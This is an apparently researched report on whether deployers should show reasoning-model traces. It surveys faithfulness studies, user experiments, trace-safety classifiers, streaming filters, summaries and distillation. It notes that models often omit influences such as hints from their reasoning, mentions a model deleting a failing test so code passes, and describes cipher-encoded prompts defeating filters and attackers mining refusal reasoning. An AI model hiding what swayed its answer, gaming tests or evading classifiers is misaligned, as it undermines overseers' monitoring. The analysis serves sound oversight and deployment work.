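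An ordinary user might benefit too. Suppose someone asks on a Wednesday for trains "next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week, and the trace begins "They want to travel in two days." The user can see the misunderstanding without knowing anything about trains. In the earlier example of counting days to 5 March 2028, anyone who remembers that 2028 is a leap year can spot the error in the line "February has 28 days". A student might learn a method from the working. Someone watching an agent make dozens of searches could stop it as soon as it started looking for the wrong thing.

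A user can spot a misread question or a wrong step as long as the mistake is visible in the text. Traceability also requires the reasoning to be faithful. A bank that keeps traces to explain why a model recommended refusing a loan needs them to show what actually led to that recommendation.

### Does the reasoning mention what swayed the answer?

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint. Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. The score is

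$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They found that when DeepSeek-R1 took the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned using the hint 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so users can't take length as a sign of openness.

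Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with gpt-oss-120b at 84.9%. R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the language model grading the traces may have been more lenient. A second grading method gave R1 94.8% on Young's data. R1's results therefore range from 39% to 95%, and a single rate means little unless readers know which hints and grading method produced it.

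How often a single model acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When the hint said that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, gpt-oss-120b acknowledged it in only 16.7% of the cases where it switched its answer.

A newer test is closer to how people use assistants. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss, clues about a person's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clues suggest the person's politics. The researchers looked at cases where the model took no firm side without the clue. They checked whether its answer with the clue followed the person's preference, and whether its reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

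If answers follow the preference at a rate $f$, and the reasoning admits it in a share $v$ of those cases, the share of replies that the model tailors without admitting it is

$$u = f(1 - v)$$

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and this is visible in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers are tailored with no sign of it in the reasoning.

All 15 models admitted the tailoring less often when the clue came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when it was in the user's message. They also admitted it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools, depending on the model. Telling models to name the source of everything they used narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. For the Qwen models, the gap narrowed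 mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the clue was in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning helps a reader who already has the rest of the conversation. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to score how much each reply had been tailored. With the reasoning included, the model ranked a tailored reply above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the reasoning lowered this by at most two percentage points, and made no clear difference when the clue came from a tool. The reasoning was therefore only a small help to a capable reader, though a person might read the text differently.

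The best evidence for showing users raw reasoning comes from comparing it with the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a planted hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. With gpt-oss-120b, 93% of traces contained such a word but none of its 819 answers did, so a user who saw only the answers would have had no sign of the hint. The share of cases with the words only in the reasoning varied greatly between models, and was 23.7% for R1.

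This method is crude because the search counted words such as "expert", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace may contain by coincidence. A trace can also mention a hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer. But coincidence can't easily explain a gap between 93% and zero.

If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that does not prove the rest of it is false, either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning, since any short text must leave out much of what the model computed. When they allowed models more text, the models mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

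### Should users read it as thought?

Some researchers object to calling the text reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the name misleads people about how to use these models by suggesting that the text consists of human-like steps and shows how the model thinks. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group at Arizona State University, concludes that the tokens improve performance but have no meaning that end users can rely on.

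Part of their evidence is that models can do well after training on incorrect traces, as long as the final solutions are correct. A trace therefore doesn't have to make sense to be useful to a model, and the model may not be using the text as a human reader would. But the content of R1's traces may still affect R1's answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studied smaller models trained on R1's outputs and found that slight changes to the internal numbers representing the reasoning could flip the final answer.

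The strongest reply, which doesn't depend on what the tokens are, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the reasoning text can contain enough information for developers to monitor models even if it is incomplete. METR suggests treating the text more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as the model's account of itself.

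The same reply applies to users who want to check an answer. "February has 28 days" is false for 2028 whether or not that sentence caused the model to answer "8 days", and a user who notices the mistake has a good reason to count again. But an answer can be wrong even when the trace has no visible mistakes. It can also be right despite a mistake in the trace, because the model may have corrected itself or reached the answer some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues are therefore right to warn against treating a trace as an explanation, but it can still be a useful place to look for errors.

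### What happens when people read raw reasoning

In one study, people found R1's raw reasoning harder to follow and more mentally demanding than summaries. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati showed 25 people R1's raw reasoning on five questions about events that overlap in time. Other groups of 25 saw summaries of under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or correct step-by-step solutions from a simple program. On a five-point scale, participants rated raw reasoning 3.46 for being easy to follow without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries. They rated its mental demand 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries. Participants only gave ratings, so the study doesn't show whether raw reasoning helped anyone find a mistake.

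Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could follow but not solve. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

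| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

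Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures for raw reasoning are milder. People who saw it accepted more of the correct answers and about the same share of the wrong ones, which was still more than half. People rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer.

None of these differences is well established. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so the gap between raw reasoning and no reasoning is about 13 judgments. Half of the answers were also deliberately wrong, so accepting one was riskier than it would be with a model that is usually right.

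The effect of seeing raw reasoning may depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw the raw reasoning judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw the raw reasoning did worse, at 63.6% compared with 80.0%. This second group was small, but a long trace could plausibly distract someone who already knows the answer.

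People also seem to treat a confusing trace as a warning. When they rated the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and were right in 55.8% of cases. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and were right in 66.7%. Tidying the text might remove that warning.

Both studies come from the research group that argues against interpreting intermediate tokens as thought. Another group needs to replicate the results on raw reasoning with more participants and newer models.

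### Persuasion and missed errors

Larger experiments have used shorter, cleaner text than a raw trace. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers advised by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a personality rating, and the researchers told them the model did not see it.

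In this second half, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77.3% of the time. Those who saw a long version of its reasoning agreed 81.7% of the time, and a short version had nearly the same effect. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2% for people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0% for those who saw the long version. Participants had already made their own decision about each candidate before seeing the model's advice, so asking users to think first did not remove the effect.

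People also miss errors in text that is much easier to read than R1's. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in short explanations of moral judgments and showed one explanation to each of 800 people. Participants flagged 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of explanations with no planted mistake. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors. The low rate for missing steps is worrying because users trying to judge why a model answered as it did will presumably find an influence it never mentions even harder to notice.

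The layout of reasoning affects how well people find errors in it, and people don't always prefer the layout that helps them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 people on six formats generated by GPT-5. With a plain list of steps, participants found the planted error 95.5% of the time. With the format they liked best, a plan followed by its execution, they found it 57.1% of the time and more often saw errors in correct text. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the exact figures are uncertain. The texts also averaged only about four steps, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would find errors in a trace thousands of words long.

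Interactive displays may help more. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that 125 people detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. *ReTrace* (2025) found that people could summarise the model's strategy better, and with less mental effort, when they had a structured overview and could open the original text than when they were shown the raw reasoning.

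Explanations also had a clear benefit in *LLM4Trust* (2026), where 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust. With a model's step-by-step explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence rose by 25%. The explanations were not raw reasoning, but the result suggests that visible steps can make people more accurate as well as more confident.

### Developers, professionals and the public

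Raw reasoning is most useful to developers debugging an application, because they can test what it suggests. If a trace shows the model treating 5/3 as 3 May, the developer can change the date format and run the request again. If the answer doesn't improve, the trace was misleading, but the developer has lost only a few minutes. Reading long traces is still hard work. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing them complained of length and repetition, and checked steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge. One asked for a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. None of the experiments above measured whether traces help developers fix faults faster.

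A professional checking a model's work may know enough to spot a bad step, but could also give up a correct judgment because the reasoning sounds sensible. The hiring experiment suggests this danger, although its participants were playing a role. Chen and colleagues expect that real experts might resist the advice because they trust their own knowledge, or follow it more readily if the reasoning uses the language of their field. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants overseeing AI agents used the visible process to find errors, but six also accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable.

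Professionals also have more reason to want a trace as a record of why a decision was made, but this is the use that the faithfulness results most undermine. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. A hospital could keep a trace to help investigate a mistake, but should not present it to a patient as the reason for a diagnosis.

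Members of the public are the least able to check the steps in a trace, but they know what they meant to ask. A trace may therefore be most useful to them for spotting a misread question, which usually takes only the first few lines. They may also like seeing some visible thinking. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people described a chatbot with no visible thinking as less warm and less engaging. The thinking in that study was short statements about the chatbot's aims and values, so the result supports showing some text while users wait but has little bearing on raw reasoning.

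Supporters claim that seeing raw reasoning helps users notice a misread question sooner, stop a failing task earlier and solve the next problem better on their own, but these experiments did not measure any of those benefits. Researchers could measure all three without asking users how much they trust the model. They would need to compare showing raw reasoning with showing a good summary and with showing no reasoning, since a summary could also reveal a misread question, with less to read and less risk of exposing harmful or private text.

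## How can a deployer follow the advice, and what does it cost?

A deployer can hide the raw reasoning, filter it, replace it with a summary or show it only to selected people. Hiding it is the cheapest and most reliable option. Filters make many mistakes on reasoning. In an August 2026 test of 18 filters, the best-balanced one missed 14% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 16% of safe ones. Summaries can be cheap, but they may leave out steps or invent them. Most deployers would do well to keep the raw text on their own servers, where engineers and monitoring software can use it, and show users a summary or nothing.

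Popular chat programs such as Open WebUI and LM Studio instead put the raw reasoning in a box that users can open with a click.

### Hiding it

The best place to remove the reasoning is the deployer's server, which receives the model's reply, sends the user only the answer and keeps the rest. If the application sends everything to the browser and hides the reasoning there, a user can find it with the browser's developer tools. When the model needs its earlier reasoning for a tool call, the server can add it to the next request without sending it to the user.

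Some hosts can leave the reasoning out of their replies. This saves the deployer some work, but the application then can't send the reasoning back during tool calls, and the deployer can't monitor it.

In Ollama, `--hidethinking` hides the trace but lets the model reason, while `--think=false` is meant to turn reasoning off. Ollama's *Thinking* explains that gpt-oss ignores true and false for the `--think` option and accepts only low, medium or high. A deployer who sets it to false for gpt-oss will therefore still have a trace to hide.

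A deployer can't hide the reasoning if the software doesn't separate it from the answer. *Fixing LM Studio gpt-oss Model Outputting Mixed Reasoning Content* describes a user who wanted gpt-oss-20b to tidy up dictated text. Given one sentence about going to a children's amusement park, the model returned several lines of reasoning about commas and question marks, followed by the corrected sentence. A program that pasted this output straight into an email would send the reasoning to the recipient.

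Users also have to wait without seeing any progress. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the screen stays empty for 40 seconds. A "thinking" indicator helps, and so do the preambles that gpt-oss sometimes writes for users. The deployer can also tell the model to begin its answer by restating the request, for example "Trains on Friday 12 June". Users can then spot a misread request without seeing the trace, though only after the model has finished reasoning.

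### Filtering it

To filter reasoning, the deployer sends each trace to a classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and displays only the traces that pass. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 classifiers on 5,000 sets of prompts, traces and answers. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags):

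$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect classifier scores 100%. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (Alibaba) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard-8B (Carnegie Mellon and Ai2) | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| LlamaGuard-4 (Meta) | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
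| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Reasoning was the hardest of the three to judge. An earlier paper, *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found larger gaps. Three experts labeled 800 answers and 800 traces from four closed models. Every classifier tested did worse on the traces, and in the worst case LlamaGuard-1's score fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The classifiers often missed dangerous steps in the middle of a trace because its conclusion was safe.

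Training a classifier on reasoning helps. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,000 labelled traces, and it scored 91.8% on their own test. Wu and colleagues did not include it in their test, so the two results are hard to compare. For applications that accept images, *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a classifier that reads the image along with the reasoning, because a text-only filter can miss a threat visible only in the image. It scored 93.1%, also on its creators' own test.

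The model card also allows a deployer to cut unsuitable passages and show the rest, but current tools seem poorly suited to this. Wu and colleagues compared the evidence that three classifiers gave for their decisions with the passages that annotators had picked out, and the best overlap on reasoning was about 15%. The score counts shared words, so it would also penalise a correct explanation in different words. Even so, withholding a flagged trace entirely is safer than trying to repair it.

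Users can also disguise their requests. When prompts were written in a simple cipher or another encoding, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on reasoning fell to 38.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's to 3.7%.

### Writing the filter's rules

gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier that takes a written policy from the deployer along with the text to judge, whereas most classifiers use a fixed definition of what is unsafe. It reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a label. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, both fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models and free to use under Apache 2.0.

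This could help catch text that reveals business rules and that ordinary filters miss. The shop in the earlier example could write, "Flag any text that mentions a discount above 10% or the conditions for offering one." The classifier might then catch "I can go higher if they're about to cancel", which a search for "20%" would miss. The shop should test this on its own traces first, because OpenAI's published tests are about harmful content.

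Those tests also suggest keeping the policy simple. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once and got credit only if they labelled a text correctly under all of them. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the original gpt-oss models. Checking one policy at a time may work better, but it takes more model calls.

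OpenAI lists two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. It can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, and it can be slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what a similar internal model examines, and sometimes runs that model in the background while the user continues.

The classifier also produces its own raw reasoning. OpenAI warns that this text may contain hallucinated content too, so a deployer shouldn't show it to users as the explanation for a blocked trace.

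### How many mistakes would a filter make?

Suppose an application sends 100,000 replies a day and 1% of the traces are unsafe. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 unsafe traces, it blocks 950 and lets 50 through.
- Of the 99,000 harmless traces, it blocks 1,980.

The filter is right about 98% of the time, but about two-thirds of the traces it blocks are harmless because harmless traces are much more common than harmful ones.

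The filter in this example is better than any that Wu and colleagues tested. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best-balanced on reasoning, missed 13.65% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe ones. At those rates, it would let about 137 unsafe traces a day reach users and block about 15,600 safe ones. Only 5% of the traces it flagged would be unsafe, compared with 82% in the test, where nearly half of all traces were unsafe.

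A deployer might do better than this in practice. Many of the safe traces in the test came from prompts about dangerous subjects, and such traces are harder to judge than those from everyday questions. Half of the models that produced the traces had been altered to stop them refusing. Three language models also supplied most of the labels, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may have been labeling errors.

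If a filter wrongly blocks a reasoning trace but the application still displays the answer, the user loses only an optional explanation, whereas a trace that the filter misses could show them someone else's medical record. Deployers can therefore make a filter for reasoning much stricter than one for answers. Qwen3Guard makes this easy because deployers can treat its third label, "controversial", as either safe or unsafe.

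### Filtering while the text streams

Applications often display text as the model writes it, so a user may have read half of a passage before it becomes harmful. "The other patient's diagnosis is" reveals nothing until the next word. In a dangerous recipe, each step may look harmless until a later one shows what the steps are for. A filter can block the later text, but the user may have already read what came before it.

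Classifiers that expect a complete text are also inefficient for checking a trace as it is generated. Qwen (2025) simulated using one by resubmitting all the text so far after every 32 tokens. For a 2,000-token trace, the classifier would process about 64,000 tokens, 32 times the length of the trace, unless the software can reuse earlier computation.

Qwen's alternative is a version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token as it arrives. It flags a text only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, to avoid reacting to a single odd word. When it checked answers, in nearly 86% of cases the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the problem. With reasoning included, it detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Since 128 tokens is roughly 100 words, an application that displays each token immediately could show a whole unsafe paragraph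 before stopping.

Holding text back until the filter has checked it solves part of the problem. Suppose a model writes $n$ tokens at $v$ tokens a second, the text has $m$ sentences, and each check takes $d$ seconds. *SentGuard* (2026) gives the total time for three methods:

$$T_{\text{end}} = \frac{n}{v} + d, \qquad T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{n}{v} + md$$

$$T_{\text{alongside}} = \frac{n}{v} + (m-1)\max\left(0,\; d - \frac{n}{mv}\right) + d$$

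The first method checks the text once, at the end. The second pauses the model after every sentence to check it, and the third checks each sentence while the model writes the next. The middle term of the third formula is zero if checking a sentence takes less time than writing one.

*SentGuard* measured 36 milliseconds per check, on replies averaging 160 tokens. As an illustration, the table applies that figure to a trace of 2,000 tokens and 200 sentences, written at 50 tokens a second:

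| Method | First text appears after | Whole trace appears after |
|---|---|---|
| Check once at the end | 40.0 seconds | 40.0 seconds |
| Pause after every sentence | 0.2 seconds | 47.2 seconds |
| Check alongside | 0.2 seconds | 40.0 seconds |

Checking the trace while the model generates it is the fastest option, though checks may take longer on a long trace than on a short reply. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that if the filter is slower than the model, the user sees text at the filter's speed. When the filter flags a problem, the user will already have read any earlier sentences that looked harmless at the time.

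A simpler solution is to withhold the trace until a filter has checked all of it. Since the model finishes its reasoning before it starts the answer, the application can display a "thinking" indicator, stream the answer, and add the checked trace in a separate panel. Users can no longer follow the reasoning as it is generated and stop a model that is going wrong, but the filter can judge each passage in context.

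### Summarising it with a second model

To produce a summary, the server sends the finished trace to a second model with instructions on what to include and what to leave out. The deployer should instruct the model to omit the deployer's own rules, passwords, other people's data and harmful content. The server then checks the summary and sends it to the user without the trace. The deployer can also run a separate classifier on the summary, which is short and written in ordinary prose.

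Summaries are easier to read than traces, as the earlier experiment with R1 showed, but they can mislead. Suppose a trace about 2028, a leap year, contains "February has 28 days". A summary that reads "I counted the days left in February and added those in March" omits the one detail that would let a user spot the error. A summary that reads "I checked whether 2028 was a leap year" describes a step that didn't happen and gives the user a false reason to trust the answer.

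Both faults are plausible in practice. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that closed models' summaries leave out most of the reasoning, and that one summary of a mathematics problem contained only remarks about formatting. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied leading models that wrote unfaithful summaries in other tasks. One of its categories covers models that plan in their reasoning to be faithful and then write something else, so a sensible-looking plan from the summarising model doesn't guarantee a faithful summary.

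Users can't detect these faults because they don't have the trace. An engineer can check a sample of summaries by finding the passage in the trace that supports each statement, then reading the trace for important steps the summary left out. The sample should include replies that turned out to be wrong, since omissions matter most there. The application should also label the text as a summary so users don't take it for the model's own words.

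The daily cost of summaries is

$$C = N(R\,p_{\text{in}} + S\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of replies, $R$ and $S$ are the average numbers of tokens in a trace and a summary, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the second model's prices per token for reading and writing.

Suppose a deployer generates 100,000 replies a day, each with a 2,000-token trace and a 100-token summary, and the second model costs \$0.10 per million tokens read and \$0.40 per million written. Reading the traces would cost \$20 a day and writing the summaries \$4, for a total of \$24, or 0.024 cents per reply. A model ten times as expensive would cost \$240 a day.

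Most of the cost comes from reading the traces, so shorter summaries save little. If the traces averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would rise to \$104. The cost also rises if the second model reasons before it writes, because hosts usually charge for reasoning as output. With 500 tokens of reasoning per summary, the original \$24 becomes \$44. A deployer can save much more by generating a summary only when a user asks for one. If users asked for one on 5% of replies, the \$24 would fall to \$1.20.

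### Showing it to selected people

A deployer can hide the trace from end users and still let some people read it, such as the engineers who debug the application or an outside auditor. The application can show users a summary of the trace, or none of it, and save the raw text in a restricted store. Each saved trace needs an identifier that links it to the reply the user received, so that an engineer investigating a complaint can find it.

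The server has to enforce the restriction. Hiding a button in the ordinary application is not enough if anyone who knows the data's address can still request it. The deployer should also record who opens each trace and remove personal data that the reader doesn't need. An engineer can usually investigate a wrong date without knowing which patient the record describes.

A deployer that restricts access to raw reasoning traces keeps their main benefits without having to make every trace fit for the public. But stored traces can become a second, less protected copy of the deployer's most sensitive data.

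To test the restriction, the deployer can put an invented name in a prompt, get the model to reason about it, and search for the name everywhere an ordinary user or employee can look, including error reports, backups and exported chats. Open WebUI's *Reasoning & Thinking Models* says that saved or exported chats may contain the reasoning as a labelled section of HTML, so a user who shares an exported chat may also share the reasoning.

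OpenAI's advice makes no exception for expert users, so a deployer that shows raw traces to a programmer is not following it. The risk is much smaller, though, if the prompt contains only the programmer's own files and no instructions the deployer needs to keep secret.

### What hiding leaves undone

A deployer that hides reasoning traces from users still has to decide how long to keep them. Deleting them immediately protects privacy but leaves no reasoning to examine if a user later reports a harmful answer. Keeping them indefinitely helps an auditor but increases the damage from a break-in. One compromise is to delete ordinary traces after a few weeks and keep those connected with complaints or serious incidents for longer. An auditor will also need the prompt, tool calls, answer and model version, because a trace is difficult to interpret on its own.

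Users who can read the reasoning sometimes notice that a model is about to do something wrong. A deployer who hides it needs a monitor to look for such cases instead, particularly if the model can send messages, spend money or change files.

A display filter is a poor substitute for a monitor because it checks whether text is fit for users to read, while a monitor checks whether the model is about to misbehave. A filter for harmful content will let through "I'll delete the failing test so that the program passes", but a monitor should stop the model from deleting the test. A trace that lists poisons before refusing to help may be unfit to display even though it shows no sign that the model intends to misbehave. The monitor also has to finish before the model acts, whereas a filter only has to finish before the text appears.

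*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring to work:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The text is readable.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the behaviour.
4. The monitor catches harm.
5. Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the model's actions alone.

Hiding the text from users doesn't help with any of these. A deployer can do little about the first three, which depend mostly on how the developer trained the model, but it can test the last two. It can set up harmless tasks that give the model an incentive to break a rule, such as a purchase just above its spending limit, and count how many violations the monitor catches. It can then repeat the test with a monitor that receives only the actions. If both monitors catch the same number, reading the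 traces may not be worthwhile for that application.

### What chat programs do by default

Li, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all providers of reasoning models showed reasoning to the public in their own products, and they named DeepSeek-R1 among the models whose full traces users could see. DeepSeek has since replaced R1, and a company can change what its app displays at any time.

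Ollama lets application developers decide whether to show the reasoning. Its guide suggests that they could animate it on screen or hide it. In the older version of the guide, reasoning is on by default for all supported models, and people who use Ollama from the command line see the trace unless they hide it. In the newer version, each model can have its own default, which an application can look up.

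Open WebUI, a program that gives people a ChatGPT-like page for models they host themselves, puts the reasoning in a collapsible box labelled "Thought" or "Thinking". Its listed settings control how it finds the reasoning, but none stops users from opening the box. An administrator might turn detection off to hide the reasoning, but the program would then treat any reasoning still inside tags as ordinary text and show it in the answer.

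LM Studio, which runs models on a personal computer, added a similar collapsible box for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in version 0.3.8, in January 2025 (LM Studio, 2025). The following month, it added an option to open new boxes automatically (LM Studio release notes, 2025). SillyTavern, another chat program, also keeps the reasoning collapsed until the user clicks on it.

Applications that used LM Studio's API were more likely to show reasoning by accident because the separate reasoning field was originally an experimental option that people had to turn on. LM Studio (2026) made it the default in March 2026 to work better with other programs. New models can still have their reasoning shown by accident. In late 2026, LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) listed a fix for Bionic, the company's newer app, which had displayed the reasoning of a model called Inkling as raw text.

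These defaults make sense for someone running a model alone, who can read the trace anyway, but they are a problem when a deployer installs the same program for other people. An employer that sets up Open WebUI and gpt-oss for its staff will, by default, show every employee the raw reasoning, which OpenAI advises against.

The employer could put a small program between the model and Open WebUI to remove the reasoning. But during a series of tool calls, gpt-oss needs its earlier reasoning, which Open WebUI normally sends back to it. The program would therefore have to store the reasoning and restore it in each of those requests. If staff use the model only for chat without tools, removing the reasoning is enough.

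## Do open releases undercut the case for hiding reasoning in closed products?

Open releases weaken some reasons for hiding raw reasoning more than others. OpenAI gives gpt-oss's raw reasoning to any company that wants to build on the model, so unsuitable content is a reason to hide reasoning from end users but not, in general, from API customers. gpt-oss also shows that a developer can publish reasoning without first training it to look good.

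The strongest remaining reason to hide reasoning is to hinder distillation. In OpenAI's own experiment, a model that learned from full reasoning traces mostly did better on cybersecurity tests than one that learned from summaries. But other researchers have taught models a great deal from summaries and visible outputs alone, and the best open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read, are only months behind the best closed ones. Hiding reasoning probably slows copying but doesn't prevent it, and it has downsides for paying customers.

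### The reasons closed developers give

OpenAI gave its original reasons for hiding o1's reasoning when it announced the model in September 2024, in a passage Willison quoted the same day. It wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as the model manipulating its user. This required the model to be free to write whatever it was thinking, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want users to see reasoning without that training. OpenAI also mentioned "competitive advantage" without explaining it. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

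In September 2026, OpenAI's post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defined protected reasoning as "the model's internal record for working through a task". Someone who extracts it can learn things the final answer leaves out and use them to reproduce the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, treats copying as a safety problem. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54%から0.2%に* (2026). A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and one that helps with biology research could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The original model may refuse harmful requests, but a copy can have the same abilities without the refusals.

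Other closed developers make the same argument about missing safeguards. It appears in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) and in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found.

A company will hide the reasoning whether it wants to protect its lead or keep dangerous abilities from spreading, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes. The commercial motive is a reason to check the safety argument against evidence from outside these companies, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

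### Unsuitable content

OpenAI advises developers not to show end users the raw reasoning from its open-weight models, and it doesn't show raw reasoning to its own end users in ChatGPT either.

OpenAI treats companies that build applications very differently depending on which model they use, though. A travel company that builds a booking assistant with gpt-oss receives all the reasoning and has to keep it from travellers. If it uses GPT-6.2 Astra, the closed model that OpenAI released in November 2026, it receives a summary at most. The company is equally able to filter the text in both cases, and OpenAI has more control over the company when it uses Astra. If OpenAI is willing to let the company handle hallucinations and offensive language in gpt-oss's reasoning, it is hard to see why the same content should be a problem in Astra's.

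Developers of closed models still have a good reason to hide reasoning that could contain the most dangerous content. An attacker could pose as a travel company, send a strong model dangerous requests, ignore its refusals and read the reasoning behind them. How much the attacker learned would depend on how much dangerous information the model could produce. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version fell short of what it calls "High" capability in both fields. OpenAI can't assume the same of its strongest closed models.

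This would justify withholding traces about pathogens, or checking who a customer is before returning such traces, but it is a poor reason to withhold traces about harmless topics such as train times. Withholding only some traces would reveal which requests the developer's filter had flagged, but a refusal usually reveals that too.

### Does publication create pressure to tidy the reasoning?

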